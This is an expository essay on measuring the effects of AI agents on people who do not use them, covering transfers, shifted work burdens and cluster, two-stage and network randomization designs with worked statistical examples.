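Transfers are easy to mistake for benefits. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and the 100 applicants with agents get 60 of them. An ordinary A/B test would show that agents raise the chance of getting a job from 40% to 60%. But if everyone had an agent, there would still be only 100 jobs, so half the applicants would go without one.

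A single transfer is usually competition, and a test that counted it as harm would fail any agent that bargained well. A pattern of transfers can be more troubling. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that people with weaker agents predictably lose in negotiations, which could let richer people dominate poorer ones. It adds that agents could also reduce inequality, particularly by weakening online platforms' power over their users.

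Many real effects are part transfer and part net loss. When Ana keeps her hour, Ben loses 0.75 hours. Ana gains 0.25 hours of that, which is a transfer, and the other 0.5 hours are a net loss. Only a measurement that includes both people can separate the transfer from the net loss.

This arithmetic can't account for violated rights. Chen and colleagues describe assistants that carry information from a user's private files into tasks involving other people, and assistants that disclose more than the recipient needs. If an agent mentions a friend's illness to the friend's landlord, it has wronged the friend even if the landlord does nothing. An evaluation should therefore count each such disclosure, whether or not it causes measurable damage.

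### Passing work on to someone else

de Fine Licht gives a detailed account of one kind of shifted burden. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks the substance the task needs, so somebody else has to check, interpret or redo it. The term describes the output and the tool, not the sender's motives. An overworked employee who tried hard and a lazy one who didn't try at all could send the same report.

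The moral reason against sending such work depends on four things:

- **Severity.** A few minutes of clarification matter much less than a report that misleads a decision-maker.
- **Avoidability.** The reason is stronger if the sender could easily have checked the draft, and weaker if an impossible deadline left no time.
- **Redundancy.** A burden counts for less if it would have arisen anyway. Suppose a colleague spends 60 minutes repairing an AI draft but would have spent 45 on the sender's own attempt. The AI model added only 15.
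- **Asymmetry.** The reason against causing harm is generally stronger than the reason to produce an equal benefit.

To illustrate the asymmetry, de Fine Licht imagines a worker who saves 30 minutes by sending barely checked AI output that takes up an hour of a colleague's time. The pair loses half an hour overall, so we can reject the choice just by adding up the time. The asymmetry matters more if the sender saves an hour and the colleague loses 45 minutes. The pair then saves 15 minutes overall, but de Fine Licht's argument still implies that saving yourself time is normally a weak excuse for imposing work on someone else.

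On this account, passing on poor AI work is wrong when it creates a substantial extra burden that the sender could reasonably have prevented. It is permissible when the burden is minor or practically unavoidable, or when a team has agreed to treat AI drafts as rough starting points. In rare cases it may be required, if limited AI output is the least harmful way to prevent serious harm such as severe burnout. Serious risks to outsiders rule this out, because clients and patients typically can't consent to the harm or absorb it. For example, a clinician close to burnout has no duty to let an AI model draft notes that could endanger patients.

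Some moral theories conflict with parts of this account. Classical act consequentialism, which judges each act by its total consequences, gives equal weight to harms and benefits of the same size. Under some duty-based theories, contributing to harm is wrong even if the harm would have happened anyway. Evaluators can avoid taking sides by reporting the sender's gain and the colleague's loss separately.

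De Fine Licht also distinguishes wrongdoing from blame. Workers decide how carefully to check a draft, but managers set the deadlines, targets, training and rules for AI use. If a trial finds that colleagues spend hours fixing the drafts they receive, punishing the senders may leave the cause in place. This is a reason for the organisation to do the measuring, since it can change those conditions when the agent can't.

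### When a non-user's loss is justified

Good advice sometimes leads to serious losses for a non-user. If a woman asks whether to leave a partner who hits her, and the agent's advice helps her leave safely, he may lose the relationship and his home. If an employee discovers that a colleague has been falsifying safety records, and the agent advises reporting it, the colleague may lose their job. A test that only added up non-users' losses would lower the agent's score for both answers. Training an agent to improve that score could lead it to encourage victims to stay and witnesses to keep quiet.

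De Fine Licht cites three conditions under which causing harm may be permissible: the person deserves it, it is necessary to avert a greater harm, or the person has consented. The second covers the abused woman, whatever her partner deserves, and the falsified records, since they put other people at risk. Consent covers competition for a job, because applicants accept that someone else may get it. An ordinary breakup fits none of the three very well. But nobody has a right to another person's company, so a good definition of harm has to allow for breakups too.

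These justifications have limits. A woman can leave her partner without publishing his medical history, and an employee can report misconduct without exaggerating it. The user's account may also be false, since an abusive person may claim to be the victim. Evaluators therefore need cases where they know the facts independently of the user's account, such as written scenarios.

### Why the definition and baseline must come first

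The size of a harm depends on what it is compared with. Yang and colleagues measure a bystander's loss as the influence the bystander's actions have when a reference assistant acts at random, minus the influence they have when the trained assistant is present. In one simulation, the bystander starts in a corner, trapped by a box. The trained assistant could move the box but leaves it there, because moving it would not help the user. This counts as a loss because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, but it would not count as one if the reference assistant did nothing.

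Ben's loss depends on the baseline in the same way. Suppose he writes notes and Ana, on her agent's advice, doesn't. He gets 0.75 hours. If she would otherwise have written notes every week, the agent's advice lost him 0.75 hours. If she would have skipped them half the time anyway, he would have averaged 1.125 hours, so the advice lost him 0.375. If a friend would have given her the same advice and she would have taken it, the agent's advice made no difference to him. Researchers could reasonably use any of these comparisons, but they should choose one before seeing the results.

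The team running a trial should also decide in advance which losses count as harm, how long to follow people and how large a loss would make it change the product. A trial might follow 1,000 non-users close to people with agents and 1,000 close to people without. If 80 people in the first group and 60 in the second report a serious loss, the first group has 20 extra losses. Of these, 12 might be lost contests, 3 justified and 5 repair work. A team that defines harm afterwards can report all 20, 8 by leaving out lost contests, or 5 by also leaving out justified losses, depending on the result it wants. Whoever sorts the cases should not know which group they came from, because people close to non-users also lose jobs and partners.

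An evaluation also needs a rule for counting benefits to outsiders. Darapaneni and colleagues note that a complete account would subtract these benefits from the harm. That is reasonable for time, since an agent that takes ten minutes of one coworker's time and saves another twenty has helped on balance. It is much less reasonable for rights, because clearer emails to ten coworkers don't make up for disclosing an eleventh coworker's diagnosis.

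### The loyalty view's reply

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that the habit of helping whoever is in the conversation is "precisely wrong" for an agent sent to deal with others on its user's behalf. One of its examples is a product that phones companies to dispute bills. An agent that worried about the company's losses would be a poor advocate. Excluding transfers from the definition of harm answers part of this objection, but the boundary is open to dispute, since the company could describe the same phone call as a burden on its staff.

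A defender of loyalty would also repeat the warning that a developer free to draw that boundary could use it as an excuse to steer users. Kolt shares this concern and wants a duty of loyalty to protect users, though he thinks loyalty alone is too narrow.

Restraint may also fail if only one developer practises it. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, selfish strategies spread through large groups because users copied whatever earned more. Limits may therefore belong in laws or workplace rules that bind every agent. Whoever writes those rules still needs to know what agents do to non-users, which is a reason to measure spillovers.

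If Ana and Ben both have agents, the agents leave both of them worse off, so even people who think an agent should be loyal only to its user have a reason to object. The case is harder when only Ana has an agent. She gains 0.25 hours, Ben loses 0.75, and an agent loyal only to her would give the same advice next week.

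## Randomizing groups to measure effects on non-users

The A/B test in the crowded office failed because users and non-users competed for the same rooms. A company with many offices can avoid this by giving the agent to everyone in some offices and to nobody in others. This is cluster randomization, which assigns whole groups of connected people, rather than individuals, to treatment or control. Medical researchers use it for the same reason. If half the patients in an intensive care unit get a treatment that prevents infection, the other half may catch fewer infections too. *Are arms-based methods required to test the stable unit treatment value assumption* calls for randomizing whole groups to keep spillover to control patients at or near zero.

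Under the rule from the earlier example, offices with the agent average −1 hour and offices without it average 0. The difference of −1 hour is the effect of a full rollout, which the A/B test missed.

This result assumes partial interference, meaning that people can affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. Two offices that book from the same pool of rooms would violate this assumption. If one had agents and the other did not, the control office would also lose time, and the measured harm would be too small. The company can avoid this by treating the two offices as one group. Where everyone's contacts overlap, as in a social network, there may be no clean way to divide people into groups, and researchers then need other designs.

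A cluster trial also can't show where the loss comes from. Everyone in a treated office is a user, so the trial has no non-users who are exposed to agents. It measures only the sum of the direct effect and the spillover effect at full saturation, and different combinations can produce the same one-hour loss. The agent might save each user two hours while crowding takes three hours from everyone, or it might waste an hour of its own user's time and affect nobody else. The company should limit bookings in the first case and repair the agent in the second.

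### Varying the number of users in each office

Two-stage randomization can separate these explanations. Hudgens and Halloran (2008), two biostatisticians who worked on vaccine trials, defined the effects that it measures. For 100 offices of 20 people, it would work like this:

1. Choose the saturations to test, such as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
2. Draw a saturation for each office at random, so that 25 offices get each one.
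3. Draw the users within each office at random. A third of 20 is not a whole number, so an office at 1/3 would have 7 users, but the figures below ignore the rounding.
4. Measure the same outcome for everybody, whether or not they have the agent.
5. Average the users and the non-users separately at each saturation.

Both the share of workers given agents in each office (the saturation) and the choice of which workers get them have to be random. If managers picked their own saturation, busy offices might ask for more agents, and their crowded rooms would look like a spillover from the agents. If workers volunteered, users might differ from non-users in other ways, such as how many meetings they organise.

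The offices in the example would produce these averages, in hours saved per week:

| Saturation | Users | Non-users | Office average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | +1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| 2/3 | 0 | −2 | −2/3 |
| 1 | −1 | – | −1 |

Every effect is a subtraction between two cells of this table.

- **Direct effect** (users minus non-users): 1 − (−1) = 2 at 1/3 and 0 − (−2) = 2 at 2/3.
- **Spillover effect** (non-users minus non-users at zero): −1 − 0 = −1 at 1/3 and −2 − 0 = −2 at 2/3.
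- **Spillover on users:** users at one saturation minus users at a lower one. Going from 1/3 to 2/3 costs each user 0 − 1 = −1, and going from 2/3 to 1 costs another hour.
- **Total effect:** users at a given saturation minus people in offices with no agents. This is +1, then 0, then −1. Where an office has both users and non-users, it equals the direct effect plus the spillover effect, so 2 − 1 = 1 at 1/3.
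- **Overall effect:** the office average minus the average at zero. This is −1/3, then −2/3, then −1. At full saturation it is the full-rollout effect.

At a saturation of 1/3, users are an hour better off than if nobody had the agent, yet the average worker loses 20 minutes. In *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017) call a treatment "diversionary" when its recipients gain partly at the expense of others in the group. Their test compares the group's average gain with the recipients' gain multiplied by their share of the group. Here the users' gain alone would raise the office average by 20 minutes, but the average falls by 20 minutes.

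The estimate that the last remaining non-user would lose about three hours is an extrapolation from lower saturations, because the table has no non-users at a saturation of 1. This estimate could be wrong if a real office has a tipping point.

An office of 20 has 77,520 possible sets of 7 users, and which set gets the agent could matter. If one employee books rooms for a whole department, giving that person an agent may have more effect than giving it to six others. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that most analyses assume only the share of users matters, not who they are. According to *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020), researchers can identify the direct and spillover effects without this assumption, but they need it or a similar one to calculate a valid margin of error.

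Analysts can also get the direct effect wrong by pooling the saturations. Suppose the company averages all users across the 1/3 and 2/3 offices, then does the same for non-users. There are twice as many users at 2/3 as at 1/3, so their average is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0)/3 = 0.33. Non-users are twice as common at 1/3, so their average is (2 × −1 + 1 × −2)/3 = −1.33. The difference is 1.67, although the direct effect is exactly 2 at both saturations. If the company gives the two saturations equal weight, users average 0.5, non-users average −1.5, and the difference is 2.

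### Job counselling in France

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012), the classic use of this design, tested help for unemployed graduates in 235 local job markets in France. The researchers sorted the markets into 47 sets of five similar areas and, within each set, randomly assigned one area to each saturation (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%). Every month they randomly selected the assigned share of eligible jobseekers in each area, and private agencies offered those people intensive counselling with a dedicated caseworker. Eligible jobseekers were under 30, had at least a two-year degree and had generally been out of work or underemployed for six months or more. Three quarters of an agency's fee depended on the client finding a lasting job and still being employed six months later.

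Eight months after assignment, Crépon and colleagues surveyed people and focused on the 11,806 who had not reported having a job at the start. Those who were offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same area who were not. An ordinary experiment would have measured only this difference. But jobseekers in these areas who were not offered counselling were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than jobseekers in areas without the programme, 37.6% of whom had one. Compared with jobseekers in areas without the programme, those offered counselling were only 0.3 points more likely to have a stable job, which is indistinguishable from zero.

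Only 43% of this group took up the offer. Adjusting for that, Crépon and colleagues estimated that for every 1,000 people who were counselled, 36 found stable jobs because of the counselling. There were about 2,300 uncounselled jobseekers in the same regions for every 1,000 counselled, and the programme displaced 48 of them. Ignoring displacement would have produced an estimate of 57 jobs gained per 1,000 people.

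The net loss of 12 jobs is a rough estimate. The 2.1-point loss was statistically significant only at the 10% level, and Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the negative total too seriously and conclude that they can't rule out a net benefit of zero. The losses were much clearer where jobs were scarce, at 7.7 points in depressed areas after the 2008 recession began and 0.9 points elsewhere. By twelve months, both the gain in stable jobs and the loss had disappeared, so the programme mostly changed who found work first.

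The experiment tested five saturations but did not show that displacement grew with saturation. One reason is that eligible graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers on average, so raising the saturation from 25% to 75% increased the share of all young jobseekers who were offered counselling by 9.5 percentage points. Less educated jobseekers may have lost jobs too, but Crépon and colleagues had no data on them.

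A trial of agents could easily have the same problem. If 5 workers in an office of 20 volunteer and all 5 get the agent, the saturation is 25%, not 100%. People who are offered an agent and never open it still lose rooms to their coworkers' agents, so dropping them from the analysis or counting them as controls would distort the result. It is safest to compare people by the group they were assigned to and report actual use separately.

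### The cost in precision

Coworkers have similar weeks, whether or not anyone has an agent, so a twentieth person from the same office adds less information than someone from another office. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups.

Suppose each person's outcome has variance σ². Any two people in the same office then have a covariance of ρσ². An average over m people adds up m variances and m(m − 1) covariances and divides by m²:

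variance of the office average = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term σ²/m is the variance for m unrelated people. The other term, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is called the design effect. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, it is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. If the company randomizes whole offices, 800 workers in 40 offices give about as much precision as 276 unrelated people, and the margin of error is 1.7 times as wide as it would be with 800 unrelated people.

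Using larger offices adds little precision. Forty offices of 100 people would contain 4,000 workers but give only as much precision as 367 unrelated people, because the design effect rises to 10.9. Eighty offices of 20 would give as much as 552. A company planning a trial should therefore try to add more groups before enlarging them.

Baird and colleagues work out what this means for a two-stage trial. The standard error of the spillover effect at saturation s, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, is the square root of

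(σ²/N) × [mρ(1/f + 1/f₀) + (1 − ρ)(1/((1 − s)f) + 1/f₀)]

where N is the number of people in the trial, f is the share of offices at saturation s, and f₀ is the share with no agents. Take the 100 offices of 20, with a quarter at each saturation, ρ = 0.1 and a standard deviation (σ) of 4 hours. At s = 1/3, the bracket equals 16 + 9 = 25, so the standard error is 4 × √(25/2,000) = 0.45 hours. The true loss of one hour is 2.2 times that, and a trial this size would detect it only about 60% of the time. It would almost certainly detect the two-hour loss at 2/3.

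The direct effect at 1/3 is larger, at two hours. Its standard error is also smaller, at 0.36 hours, because comparing users with non-users in the same office cancels out differences between offices. A trial can therefore find a clear benefit to users while being too small to detect the harm to non-users. A finding of "no significant effect on non-users" from such a trial is reassuring only if the margin of error is narrow enough to rule out a meaningful harm.

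### Choosing the saturations

Testing more saturations gives more information about spillovers but leaves fewer groups at each saturation. Baird and colleagues calculate the resulting loss of precision for 100 groups of 10 people with ρ = 0.1. The standard errors below are in standard deviations of the outcome. Both columns compare people in groups that have the treatment with people in groups that don't, averaged over the saturations tested.

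| Saturations | Standard error for treated people | Standard error for untreated people in treated groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 100% | 0.087 | Cannot be estimated |
| 0, 50% | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| 0, 21%, 88% | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 0, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0.113 | 0.120 |

The bottom row uses the French experiment's saturations. These make the standard error for untreated people about a quarter larger than testing only 0 and 50% would, but they can show whether harm grows steadily or jumps at some point as saturation rises.

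If researchers only want to measure how quickly effects change with saturation, the best design in this example has half the groups at 13% and half at 87%, with no untreated groups. But that design can't show whether people are better or worse off than before the treatment arrived. With only two saturations, 0 and 50%, Baird and colleagues would leave about 45% of groups untreated, because both users and non-users are compared with those groups.

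If people don't affect one another, there is no reason to use intermediate saturations. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (Cai, Pouget-Abadie and Airoldi, 2022) shows that the best choice in that case is always either to randomize whole groups or to randomize individuals within every group. For a company that suspects spillovers and is deciding on full rollout, it makes sense to include saturations of 0 and 100%, so that the main result needs no extrapolation, and at least one in between to measure what happens to non-users.

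Few researchers run such trials. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* describes two-stage vaccine trials as "rarely conducted or justified". A company that has 100 offices and controls its own software licences can run one more easily than most vaccine researchers can, but a start-up selling an agent to individuals has no offices to randomize.

### Randomizing users and measuring other people

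Many non-users are outside the organisation running the trial or have no connection to each other. A trial can still randomize the users and collect outcomes from the people around them, so the unit of randomization differs from the unit of outcome.

Alibaba tested an AI customer service assistant this way. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes how the company randomly assigned some of 5,940 recently hired service workers to get suggested replies from the assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The workers handled about 2.56 million chats, and the outcomes included ratings from customers, who did not operate the assistant. The same approach would work when teachers use an agent to write feedback. Researchers would compare students of teachers who were assigned an agent with students of teachers who were not.

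The design effect applies to any group of non-users affected by the same user. A teacher with 20 students has m = 20, so with ρ = 0.1 the design effect is again 2.9. If the trial measures one partner per user, m is 1 and the design effect is also 1, so the trial needs comparatively few non-users.

Couples can also be randomized in two stages. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) develops the analysis for households. A trial would randomly assign each pair to have no agent, one agent or two, and a coin toss would decide who gets the agent in pairs with one. In pairs like Ana and Ben, who write handover notes unless an agent advises against it, having two agents leaves each person half an hour worse off than having no agents would. Only the pairs with one agent would show that each person's loss comes from the other person's agent, because in those pairs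 the user gains 0.25 hours and the non-user loses 0.75.

A non-user who deals with several participants may be exposed to both arms of a trial. For example, a customer might speak to a worker with an AI tool on Monday and one without it on Tuesday. The registered plan for a 2026 trial at a technology firm, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, avoids this by assigning customers along with employees, so that every employee a customer speaks to is in the same arm. This is harder with email, since one recipient may hear from dozens of senders in both arms. The groups of senders and recipients overlap, so email trials need the network designs mentioned above.

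Users may also behave differently when they have the agent for only part of their work. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses an experiment in Wisconsin in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. The analysis assumed that the cases did not affect one another. But a judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore the score if it is available for only half of them. In one of the paper's models, the judge follows the algorithm only once the share of cases with a score exceeds a threshold. If that threshold were 60%, an experiment with scores for half the cases would find no effect, while a full rollout could change many decisions.

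The same could happen with a teacher who has an agent's help with half the essays. A two-stage design can check for this by treating each teacher as a group and giving different teachers help with different shares of their essays. Raji and Liu say researchers have not yet widely used such designs to study decisions made with algorithms.

### Listing contacts before assignment

Before anyone gets an agent, the team running a trial has to decide whose outcomes to collect. Suppose 200 people with partners get the agent and 200 do not. Over the next three months, 20 couples in the agent group separate and 10 in the control group do. If researchers only then ask participants for their partners' contact details, the list will omit 20 former partners from the agent group and 10 from the control group, and the partners still on it may seem content.

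Agents can also add people to the list, because someone whose agent drafts messages may start writing to more colleagues, and those new contacts will differ from the old ones. Crépon and colleagues saw a similar risk when they grouped jobseekers by occupation. They used records from before the experiment because the counselling could have changed both where people looked for work and what they said about it.

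A practical list would name fixed roles, such as a partner, a close relative and the five coworkers a participant meets most often. Researchers can identify the coworkers from calendars and staff lists, which is better than relying on memory. If the trial can survey only two of the five, researchers should choose them at random rather than let participants nominate them, because participants may prefer people who like them. The list should also record who already has an agent and who is a contact of more than one participant. Once assignment begins, researchers should not remove anyone from the list, even if the participant no longer speaks to that person.

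A fixed list of people will miss strangers and anyone the user meets later. To capture effects on them, researchers can count events that leave a record in both arms, such as rooms reserved but not used or complaints from outside the company. This doesn't require identifying everyone affected.

### What to ask, and whom

To show a trade-off between users and non-users, the trial needs at least one outcome measured in the same units for both, such as hours worked or time spent looking for a room. Other outcomes depend on the relationship between the user and the non-user. Coworkers can report how long they spent repairing drafts, markers who don't know which teachers had an agent can grade students' work, and partners can answer questions about conflict and how well they feel treated. Serious events, such as losing a job or having private information disclosed, should be counted separately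 because an average can hide a few very bad outcomes.

Researchers should ask non-users directly about the effects on them, because users may see those effects differently. A user who followed an agent's advice to "set firm boundaries" with a sister may report that the relationship has improved, while the sister may disagree. Where possible, non-users should not know whether the user has an agent, since those who know may blame it for an ordinary argument. Asking questions before assignment also helps, because much of the difference between couples existed before the trial and researchers can subtract it.

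Activity logs can measure some effects without a survey. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) used data from Microsoft products to track how more than 6,000 workers spent their time, including reading email and attending meetings, without access to the content of their work. Such logs would show whether coworkers spent longer on email, but not whether the emails upset them.

The length of follow-up can change the conclusion. Crépon and colleagues surveyed people at 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, and would have missed that the effects faded if they had stopped at 8 months. Damage to a friendship might instead become visible only after months of slightly colder messages.

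### People with no account

A user accepts terms of service and can join a trial by ticking a box, but the user's partner hasn't agreed to anything. Under US federal research rules, people count as research subjects if a researcher obtains identifiable private information about them, so a partner can become one without being contacted. Those rules don't cover everything a company does to test its own product, so the company's own standards matter more.

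Participants can pass on an invitation to their contacts, so that researchers learn a contact's name only if the contact agrees to take part. The invitation should explain that someone they know may receive an AI agent, what the questions cover and how to withdraw. Answers should go straight to the researchers, and the user should never see them. This is essential when the contact is the user's partner, because an abusive user could punish the contact for honest answers. For the same reason, contacts need a way to decline without the user finding out.

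It is best to ask for consent before assignment, because people who refuse at that stage can't be reacting to the agent, so their refusal doesn't make the two arms different. Refusals do still limit who the results apply to. If partners in unhappy relationships mostly refuse, researchers will learn little about the relationships where bad advice could do the most damage.

Coworkers who agree to answer a survey have not thereby agreed to be harmed, and they lose rooms whether or not they answer it. The usual protections are to start with low-risk uses, have someone independent review the results as they come in, and stop early if non-users are suffering serious losses. Privacy rules can also block access to the best data. Crépon and colleagues could not link their experiment to tax and social security records for confidentiality reasons, so they had to run surveys instead.

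### When harmed people don't answer

A drawback of surveys is that harm can affect who responds. Suppose 200 of 1,000 contacts of people with agents are harmed, compared with 100 of 1,000 contacts of people without agents, so the agent harms an extra 10 people per 100. Half of the harmed people and 80% of the others answer the survey.

| | With agents | Without agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed people who answer | 100 | 50 |
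| Other people who answer | 640 | 720 |
| Response rate | 74% | 77% |
| Harm among those who answer | 13.5% | 6.5% |

The survey estimate is 7 extra cases per 100 instead of 10, and the only sign of the bias is a three-point gap in response rates. The bias could also go the other way if angry people are more likely to respond. Researchers can calculate limits by assuming the worst and the best about everyone who didn't respond. Here, the true difference could be anywhere from 18 fewer cases per 100 to 31 more, so the limits don't show whether the agent is harmful.

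*A Bayesian Analysis of Two-Stage Randomized Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (2021) develops a statistical model for trials in which some outcomes are missing and some people do not follow their assignment. A model can narrow the limits, but only with an assumption about why people didn't answer. Better data collection is more convincing. The French survey took ten minutes, was available online, by phone and on paper, and had response rates of 77.9% among people offered counselling and 78.9% among the rest. Alibaba received about 0.39 million ratings for 2.56 million chats, or roughly 15%. With so many ratings missing, a small change in which customers leave one could look like a change in service. A team that can't reach everybody can pick a random sample of the people who did not answer and spend most of its remaining budget on finding them.

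To measure spillovers, evaluators should compare response rates between non-users in groups with agents and people in groups without agents. Similar rates among users and non-users in the same office are much less informative, because both have been exposed to agents.

### Setting a limit on harm in advance

Suppose an agent saves each user two hours a week but takes half an hour a week from each non-user. If half the people have it, the average gain is 0.75 hours, and a company that looks only at the average will launch. A separate limit on harm to non-users prevents this. Before the trial, the company might register publicly that it won't launch if non-users lose more than 15 minutes a week on average, however much users gain. The argument for such a limit is that the time users gain doesn't compensate the non-users who lose time. Someone who thinks large benefits should outweigh small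 losses can choose a higher limit, but should have to set it before seeing the results.

A trial should set limits on only a few harms. If it checks 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and a company that gets a false alarm on one outcome may feel entitled to dismiss a real alarm on another.

The evaluators also have to specify in the registration whether an inconclusive result allows or blocks the launch. In the earlier example of a trial that followed 1,000 non-users in each group, 80 of those close to people with agents reported a serious loss, compared with 60 of the others. That is 2 extra losses per 100 people, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 4.2, even before adjusting for contacts who share a user. The agent passes if the rule is to stop the launch only when harm is statistically significant, because the interval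 includes zero, but it fails if the trial must rule out 3 or more extra losses per 100, because the interval extends above 3.

Under the first rule, a company benefits from running a small trial, because small trials give wide intervals, which nearly always include zero. Under the second, a small trial will almost never clear the agent, so the company has to pay for enough data. The cost is not prohibitive. With 1,000 non-users in each group and a usual rate of 6 losses per 100, an agent that caused no extra losses would pass about 80% of the time.

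## Network A/B testing when groups overlap

A worker in the crowded office may also be a wife, a sister, a school parent and a member of a choir. Her agent can affect people in all of these circles, and most of those people belong to other circles she knows nothing about. Dividing such a network into separate groups always cuts some of the ties that carry spillovers.

Researchers can still run a trial if they are willing to assume which ties matter. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, write this assumption as an exposure mapping, a rule that reduces everyone's treatment assignments to the few features assumed to matter for one person:

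D_i = f(Z, θ_i)

Here Z is the list of everyone's assignments, θ_i is what the researchers know about person i, such as a list of friends, and D_i is the resulting exposure. A simple mapping has four exposures:

- The person has the agent, and so does at least one contact.
- The person has the agent, but no contact does.
- The person has no agent, but at least one contact does.
- Neither the person nor any contact has the agent.

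Under this mapping, each person has only four potential outcomes, however many people are in the trial. The effect on non-users is the average outcome for people without an agent when at least one of their contacts has one, minus their average outcome when none of their contacts does.

### Weighting people by their chance of exposure

Even when researchers assign agents at random, non-users' exposure to them is not random. Someone with ten contacts is much more likely to know a user than someone with one, so non-users who know a user tend to have more contacts than those who don't. Comparing the two groups directly would mix the effect of the agent with the effect of having more contacts.

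The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for this by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to end up with the exposure they got. The estimated average outcome under exposure d is

(1/N) × Σ 1(D_i = d) × Y_i / π_i(d)

where N is the number of people, Y_i is person i's outcome, and π_i(d) is that person's probability of having exposure d. The term 1(D_i = d) equals 1 for people who had the exposure and 0 for everyone else.

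Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of 800 people gets an agent. Half of them are quiet, with one contact each, and half are sociable, with ten. A quiet non-user who knows a user loses 1 hour a week and a sociable one loses 4, so the average loss from this exposure across all 800 people is 2.5 hours. A quiet person has a 1 in 4 chance of having no agent while their contact has one. For a sociable person the chance is almost 1 in 2, because at least one of ten contacts nearly always gets an agent. About 100 quiet and 200 sociable people will therefore have this exposure, and their unweighted average loss is 3 hours. The estimator weights each quiet person by 4 and each sociable person by 2, which gives (100 × 4 × 1 + 200 × 2 × 4)/800 = 2.5.

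Researchers know how they assigned the agents, so they can find each π_i by simulating the assignment thousands of times and counting how often person i gets each exposure. Aronow and Samii tried the method on real friendship networks from American schools, with simulated effects. The true effect of having a treated friend was about 0.5 after-school activities, and a plain comparison overstated it by 0.42. The weighted estimates had no visible bias.

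They also analysed a real experiment in which 28 of 56 schools hosted a programme against student conflict, and a random half of the eligible students in those schools took part. The outcome was whether students reported wearing the programme's wristband. Eligible students who did not take part but had a friend who did were 15 percentage points more likely to report wearing one than students in schools without the programme (95% confidence interval 10 to 21), which is clear evidence of spillover between friends. For those with no participating friend, the estimate was 6 points (−7 to 18), so the trial showed no clear effect on them.

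### Why individual randomization fails

A company deciding on full rollout needs to know what happens when a person and all their contacts have the agent. If a fair coin flip decides each assignment, the chance that a person with ten contacts and all ten of those contacts get the agent is (1/2)^11, or 1 in 2,048. In a trial of 10,000 such people, only about five would have the agent along with all their contacts.

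The company could relax the requirement and count people with the agent as fully exposed if most of their contacts have it, and people without the agent as fully unexposed if most of their contacts lack it, using the same threshold for both. Suppose hours saved follow a version of the office rule, 2 × (has the agent) − 3 × (share of contacts who have it), so the true full-rollout effect is −1. The table shows what individual randomization would produce with 10,000 people. In the second row, people without the agent count as unexposed if at most one of their contacts has it.

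| Contacts who must have the agent | Usable people with the agent | Average estimate, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 5 | −1 |
| At least 9 | 54 | −0.45 |
| At least 8 | 273 | +0.07 |
| Any number | 5,000 | +2 |

The strict condition gives the right answer on average, but five people are far too few for a reliable estimate. Each looser condition adds people but moves the estimate further from the truth. *Data-adaptive exposure thresholds for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator of the Average Treatment Effect* (2024) proposes using the trial's own data to choose the threshold with the smallest expected squared error, which counts both bias and noise.

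*Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) shows that if the design ignores the network, the variance of any unbiased estimator grows exponentially with the number of contacts. Researchers have to change how they assign the agents, because a better estimator can't fix this. They can give everyone in a cluster the same assignment. If a person and their ten contacts fall into three clusters, and each cluster has a 50% chance of getting the agent, the chance that all three get it is 1 in 8. About 1,250 of the 10,000 people would then be fully exposed to the agent.

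### Graph cluster randomization

Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, turned this idea into a general method. For a personal agent, it would work like this:

1. Draw the network, with a link between two people if one person's agent could affect the other.
2. Divide the network into clusters, so that as many links as possible fall inside a cluster.
3. Toss a coin for each cluster, and give the agent to everyone in it or to nobody.
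4. Choose the condition for full exposure, such as a person and all their contacts having the agent.
5. For each person, count the clusters that contain that person or any of their contacts. If there are s of them and each gets the agent with probability p, the person's chance of full exposure is p^s. The chance that nobody in the circle has the agent is (1 − p)^s.
6. Weight the fully exposed people by the inverse of these probabilities, and subtract the average without the agent from the average with it.

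Bigger clusters cut fewer ties, but they also leave fewer independent coin tosses. Ugander and colleagues calculate the best size for a ring of people in which each person has two contacts. If full exposure to the treatment produces the same outcome Y for everyone and full exposure to control produces zero, the variance of the estimate in a ring of n people is approximately

(c/2 + 2 + 4/c) × Y²/n

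for clusters of c people, where c is at least 2. The multiplier in front of Y²/n is 5 for pairs, 4.83 for clusters of three and 7.4 for clusters of ten. With individual randomization it is 7.5, so clusters of ten are barely better than none. The best clusters have three people, the same size as a person and their two contacts.

Groups in real networks overlap, so any single division into clusters leaves some people bordering many of them. In *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization*, Ugander and Yin (2020) suggest randomizing the division as well as which clusters get the treatment. In their example, one person's circle falls into one cluster and another's into five, so their chances of full exposure are 1/2 and 1/32. The inverses of these chances, 2 and 32, determine how much noise the two people add to the estimate, and they sum to 34. A second division swaps the two people's positions.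 If researchers pick between the two divisions at random, each person's chance is about 0.27 and the sum of the inverses falls to about 7.5.

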